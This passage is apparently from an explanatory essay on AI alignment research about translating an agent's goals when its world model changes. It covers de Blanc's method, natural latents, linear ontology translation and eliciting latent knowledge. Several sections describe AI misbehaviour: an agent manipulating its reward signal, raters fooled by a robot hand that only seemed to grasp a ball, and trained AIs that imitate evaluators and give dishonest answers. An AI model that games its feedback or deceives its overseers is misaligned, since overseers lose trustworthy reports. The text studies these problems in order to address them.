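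Programmers could avoid the crisis by defining utility in terms of the agent's inputs, such as a reward signal, because the possible inputs stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people build agents to change the outside world, and the signal is only a proxy for those changes. The agent may also try to manipulate the signal.

He proposes translating the utility function instead, and develops a method for models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the hidden state changes with probabilities that depend on the action, and the agent receives a sensor reading that depends on the resulting state. He looks for a map that assigns each state of the new model a set of probabilities over states of the old one. If a new-model state maps to old state A with probability 0.7 and old state B with probability 0.3, its utility is 0.7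 × U(A) + 0.3 × U(B).

Finding a good map from new states to old also requires a second map from old states to new. The method scores the two maps together by how well they let each model reproduce the other's predictions. For any new state and action, the agent can predict the result directly in the new model, or it can translate the state into the old model, predict the result there, and translate that back. The relative entropy between the two predictions counts against the maps. The method does the same in the other direction and also compares the predicted sensor readings. De Blanc's program starts with random maps and keeps making small changes that lower the total penalty.

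### A corridor that turns out to be longer

In de Blanc's test, the agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc thinks it should clearly go to the right end of the longer corridor, though at a stretch someone could argue for the fourth square.

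The program found several solutions, and the table shows the best of ten runs. The last column shows what the same map would imply for another goal, that of standing on the third square.

| Square in the new corridor | Square in the old corridor | Utility if the goal is the right end | Utility if the goal is the old third square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
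| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The map gives the answer de Blanc wanted, but reaching the right end is an easy test because the agent can see when it has got there. A utility function defined on sensor readings, the approach he rejects, would have given the same answer. Reaching the old third square is a harder test, because the agent can't tell that square from the second by looking. The map makes the new fourth square the best place to stand and the middle square half as good. Whether this is right is hard to say, since the old goal could have meant "third from the left" or "next to the right end", which are now different squares.

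The map also makes poor predictions in the middle of the corridor. An agent that moves right from the third of the five squares will reach the fourth. If it predicts the result through the old model, it gives the fourth square a probability of only 0.36 and the right end 0.50. No map could eliminate this error, because a corridor of four squares can't behave exactly like one of five.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors, actions and time steps stay the same. He suggests that before switching the agent on, programmers could describe a family of possible ontologies and translate the utility function into each. That would work only if the family included the ontology the agent later adopts.

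The method also can't assign utilities outside the old range, because the new utilities are averages of old ones. An agent that discovered something better than anything in its old model could value it no more highly than the best thing it already knew.

Another problem is that the method doesn't use the agent's values when searching for a map. In the rescue agent's old model, living people stay alive and pulseless people stay pulseless, whatever the agent does. A chilled person fits neither category, since they have no pulse but have a 50% chance of waking if treated. The map therefore has to represent them as a mix of "pulseless" and "alive". The proportions depend on how many actions the agent has, because the method adds up the errors across all actions.

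A simplified calculation, which counts only errors about the chilled person and only in one direction, shows how much this matters. If the agent can only treat or wait, the best map makes the chilled person one-sixth "alive". Adding seven actions that do nothing for casualties, such as waving a flag, lowers that share to one-twentieth. If "alive" is worth 100 and "pulseless" is worth 0, the added actions reduce the chilled person's value from about 17 to 5.

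### An agent told to make diamond

Researchers in agent foundations, who study idealised agents mathematically, call the general difficulty the *ontology identification problem*. An agent has a goal written in one ontology and must identify what the goal refers to in any ontology it learns later. Their usual example is an agent told to make as much diamond as possible. They chose diamond because its definition is fairly exact and requires no moral judgement, so most of the remaining difficulty is in translating the goal between ontologies.

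Suppose programmers give an agent the goal of making diamond, which they define as carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. They write this goal in a model where matter consists of indivisible atoms of about a hundred kinds. The agent later learns that atoms have nuclei made of protons and neutrons, with electrons around them. Its new model may have no variable for "carbon". If the agent looks for carbon and finds none, every plan has the same value, so it has no reason to prefer one. It could instead keep the old model just for scoring plans, but then it might choose a plan for which the old model wrongly predicts a lot of carbon.

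The agent could also look for the closest match to carbon in the new model. "Nuclei with six protons" is a good match, and chemists would accept it. But about 99 percent of natural carbon atoms also have six neutrons, so "six protons and six neutrons" fits almost as well. An agent that chose this second match would assign no utility to a diamond made of carbon-13, although chemists would call it a diamond.

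People can correct this mistake easily because they agree about what they meant. The number of protons determines almost all of an atom's chemistry, so "six protons" preserves nearly everything the old concept was useful for. But for a wrong variable such as a time of death exact to the second, the new model may contain no match that everyone would accept.

### The pointers problem

The diamond agent's programmers wrote the old ontology themselves, but nobody has written down the ontology in which people's own values are expressed. John Wentworth, a researcher in agent foundations, uses the term *pointers problem* for the problem of connecting those values to the right things in another model.

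His essay *The Pointers Problem* begins with an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a distant country, but the pictures don't make this obvious. The person therefore ranks that world about level with another that has no genocide, even though they would prefer the world without it.

A preference can depend on a *latent variable*, something in a person's model of the world that they infer rather than observe. For example, the mother of a missing climber wants her son to be alive. A forged letter from him might convince her for a while that he is, but it wouldn't give her what she wants. To help her, an AI has to find whatever corresponds to "my son is alive" in its own model. Its model may have nothing that corresponds to some of the things people care about.

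The damage depends on how the missing variable enters the utility function. Suppose a man gives 100 units of utility to each relative in good health and one unit to each ancestor's ghost that rests in peace. An AI whose model contains no ghosts can drop the second term and still help his relatives. But if he cared about health only because it prepares the soul for an afterlife, an AI without souls in its model would have no term left to maximize.

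Even dropping the small term may be a mistake. The man burns incense for the ghosts, but if he learned that there were none, he might still value the custom or the comfort it gives his family. Comparing the two models won't show whether he would, because that depends on how he would want his values to change. Armstrong's concept extrapolation relies on people to help with the same kind of choice. The AI may also be wrong. If it mistakenly believes that a patient feels no pain, even a perfect translation of the family's values into its model will lead to plans they have good reason to refuse.

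### Concepts that carry over to another model

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one agent can be sure that its concept is a function of another agent's concepts, however the other agent thinks. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world but explain them with different latent variables. Each agent's latent variable has to screen off the two parts from each other, accounting for the whole connection between them, a condition they call *mediation*.

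They prove that Alice can be sure of the translation if and only if her latent variable also satisfies a second condition, *redundancy*, which means she can work out its value from either part alone. They call a variable that satisfies both conditions a *natural latent*.

Suppose someone tears a ticket in two, and each half later picks up its own stains. The serial number satisfies redundancy because anyone can read it from either half. But the torn edges also match, so someone who knows the number can still learn about one half from the other, and so the number alone doesn't satisfy mediation. The natural latent is the number together with the shape of the tear.

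The ticket example illustrates why the theorem holds. Bob's latent variable has to account for everything that connects the halves. Both halves show the number, so if his variable left the number uncertain, one half would still give information about the other. His variable must therefore determine the number, even if he has never thought of it as a serial number.

Redundancy is necessary because Bob may choose a complete description of the left half as his variable. This satisfies mediation, since the right half can't add anything about a left half that is already fully known. Alice's variable is then a function of Bob's only if it can be recovered from the left half. Bob could have chosen the right half instead, so Alice's variable must be recoverable from that half too.

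Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Any small region of the gas gives a precise estimate of the temperature. Once the temperature is known, the detailed state of one region gives almost no information about a distant region, so temperature is close to a natural latent.

This could help de Blanc's agent, whose goal is to maintain a temperature. Its new quantum model need not mention atoms, which the old model did. But if the new model makes the same predictions about separate regions of the gas and accounts for the connection between them, its variables must approximately determine the temperature. The goal then still has a meaning, even though the agent can no longer use the original definition.

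### Approximate translation

Few real concepts meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell prove that the result still holds approximately when the errors are small. Let *r* be the uncertainty about Alice's concept, in bits, that remains after someone has seen only one of the two parts. Let *m* be the error in Bob's mediation, also in bits. Given Bob's latent variable, at most *m* + 2*r* bits of uncertainty about Alice's concept remain.

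In the worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. The concept is which side came up more often in the first batch. Given the bias, the batches are independent, so *m* is 0. Carol can nearly always tell from the second batch which side led in the first, with 0.058 bits of uncertainty left on average. The theorem therefore guarantees that the bias determines the leading side to within about 0.12 bits.

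An average uncertainty of 0.12 bits could come from a 1.6 percent chance of error in every case, or from a complete toss-up in 12 percent of cases and no doubt in the rest. Carol's uncertainty is concentrated in a few cases, because it comes mainly from coins that are almost fair.

How an agent divides the data also matters. Wentworth and Lorell's guarantee weakens as the number of parts grows, so it is poor if the agent treats 1,000 die rolls as 1,000 parts. It is much better if the agent treats the first 500 rolls as one part and the last 500 as the other.

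### Whether the concepts people value qualify

Suppose two thermometers measure a casualty's temperature at different places deep in the body. Either reading shows whether the person is chilled, so "chilled" satisfies redundancy. It doesn't satisfy mediation, because the readings remain correlated even when we know the person is chilled. If one is 22 °C, the other is probably about 22 °C too. Bob's variable must still determine anything that both readings reveal, including "chilled". Coarse everyday categories can therefore carry over to another model without being natural latents.

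The rescue agent cares about whether a person would recover with treatment, and that variable doesn't carry over in this way. Each chilled person has an even chance of recovering, whatever the thermometers read. Bob could predict both readings perfectly with a model that contains nothing about recovery. The two agents would then share the concept "chilled" but not the reason it matters. To share that too, they would also need to predict the results of treatment.

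Wentworth and Lorell don't discuss values, and their theorem gives no reason to expect a concept to meet the conditions because people care about it. "Person" may come close in ordinary life, where someone's face, voice and DNA nearly always lead to the same answer. In Schiavo's case, DNA and the state of the cortex pointed to different answers. If one case in 10,000 is like this, and seeing only part of the evidence in those cases leaves both answers equally likely, the average uncertainty is just 0.0001 bits. So a concept can pass the approximate test almost perfectly without settling the cases that people argue about. An agent that pursues the concept might make those cases common.

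The theorem has a more general limit after an ontological crisis. It requires both models to make the same predictions, but an agent usually abandons a model because its predictions were wrong. Wentworth and Lorell therefore claim only that concepts carry over where the old theory predicted correctly. Although the theorem guarantees that a translation exists, they also point out that the agents would still have to find out which of their words refer to the same thing.

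### Linear translations and human feedback

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, consider a more specific kind of translation. In their model, a person evaluates what an AI does by multiplying the amount of each feature by how much the person likes that feature, then adding the results. For a day of rescue work, the features might be lives saved, worth 100 each, and treatments given, worth −10 each.

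The AI may describe the day with other features, such as the number of warm people treated, *w*, and the number of chilled people treated, *c*. These *w* + *c* treatments save 0.5 × *c* lives on average. The person's values in the AI's terms are therefore 100 × 0.5*c* − 10 × (*w* + *c*) = 40*c* − 10*w*.

Lang and Forré call such a rule a *linear ontology translation*, because it computes the person's features by multiplying the AI's features by fixed numbers and adding the results. Such a translation doesn't always exist. If a rescue succeeds only when a doctor and a rewarming machine are both present, no weighted sum of "doctor present" and "machine present" matches the rescue's success in all four cases, so the AI would need "both present" as a separate feature.

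The translation also has to reproduce what the person *believes* about the features, because people reward what they think happened. Lang and Forré mention an early experiment in which an AI was learning to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand. People watching on video sometimes approved because they thought the hand was holding the ball when it was only in front of the ball. An AI that knew about this illusion could conclude that they wanted the ball grasped, and try to grasp it.

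The researchers prove that an AI with a translation of this kind can infer people's values using its own features, without knowing exactly how people think. This works if the feedback, interpreted through the AI's features, leaves only one possible answer, which it may not. In one of their examples, a person rates four pieces of code and fails to notice a security flaw in one of them. The ratings would be the same whether the person hated security flaws or loved them, so the AI might infer that flaws are good. If the person also rates code with a flaw they do notice, the ambiguity disappears, even though they still misjudge the first, but the AI has to know which flaw they missed.

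Wentworth and Lorell's conditions guarantee that some translation exists, though it may be too complicated to find. Lang and Forré show how useful a simple translation would be, but have to assume a simple one exists. They suggest looking for it in large AI models, because other researchers have found linear maps from the internal states of language models to concepts people can recognise. This is a proposal for experiments, and nobody yet knows whether those concepts include everything people value.

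### Honest answers about hidden variables

If an AI's model contains the right variable, people could ask the AI for that variable's value. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) studies whether training can make the AI answer honestly. It defines an honest answer as the value the AI considers most probable, given what it has observed.

Despite its title, the paper proves a fairly limited result. It assumes that trainers reward answers that match an evaluator's best guess, that the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, and that training doesn't favor any of the AIs that do as well as possible on the training cases over the others. Under these assumptions, training *may* produce an AI that gives the answers the evaluator would give, even when the AI believes something else.

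Suppose doctors who judge by the pulse train an AI to answer the question "Can this person be saved?" They train it in a hot country, where their answers are always right. An honest AI and one that imitates the doctors will both score perfectly. On a glacier, the honest AI will say that chilled people with no detectable pulse can be saved, and the imitator will say they can't.

Friedl and colleagues prove the stronger result that if evaluators make mistakes in training and an AI can learn to predict those mistakes, every AI that performs as well as possible is dishonest. If the doctors had trained the AI on the glacier, an honest AI would have lost marks for every chilled person.

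The weaker result doesn't show that training is likely to produce an imitator, because the way the AI learns might favour honesty. It also doesn't apply to trainers who choose between equally successful AIs by examining how they work inside.

Both results also assume that the AI's model has the same variables as the true model of its environment, and that every question clearly refers to one of them. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions set aside differences in ontology, and ask what an honest answer would be if the question were about something missing from the AI's model. Suppose a doctor asks for the exact second of a patient's death, and the AI's model, like Charpier's, has no identifiable point of no return. Then the AI has no most probable second to report. It could say when the slow wave in the brain began, but the doctor might write that down as the time of death.
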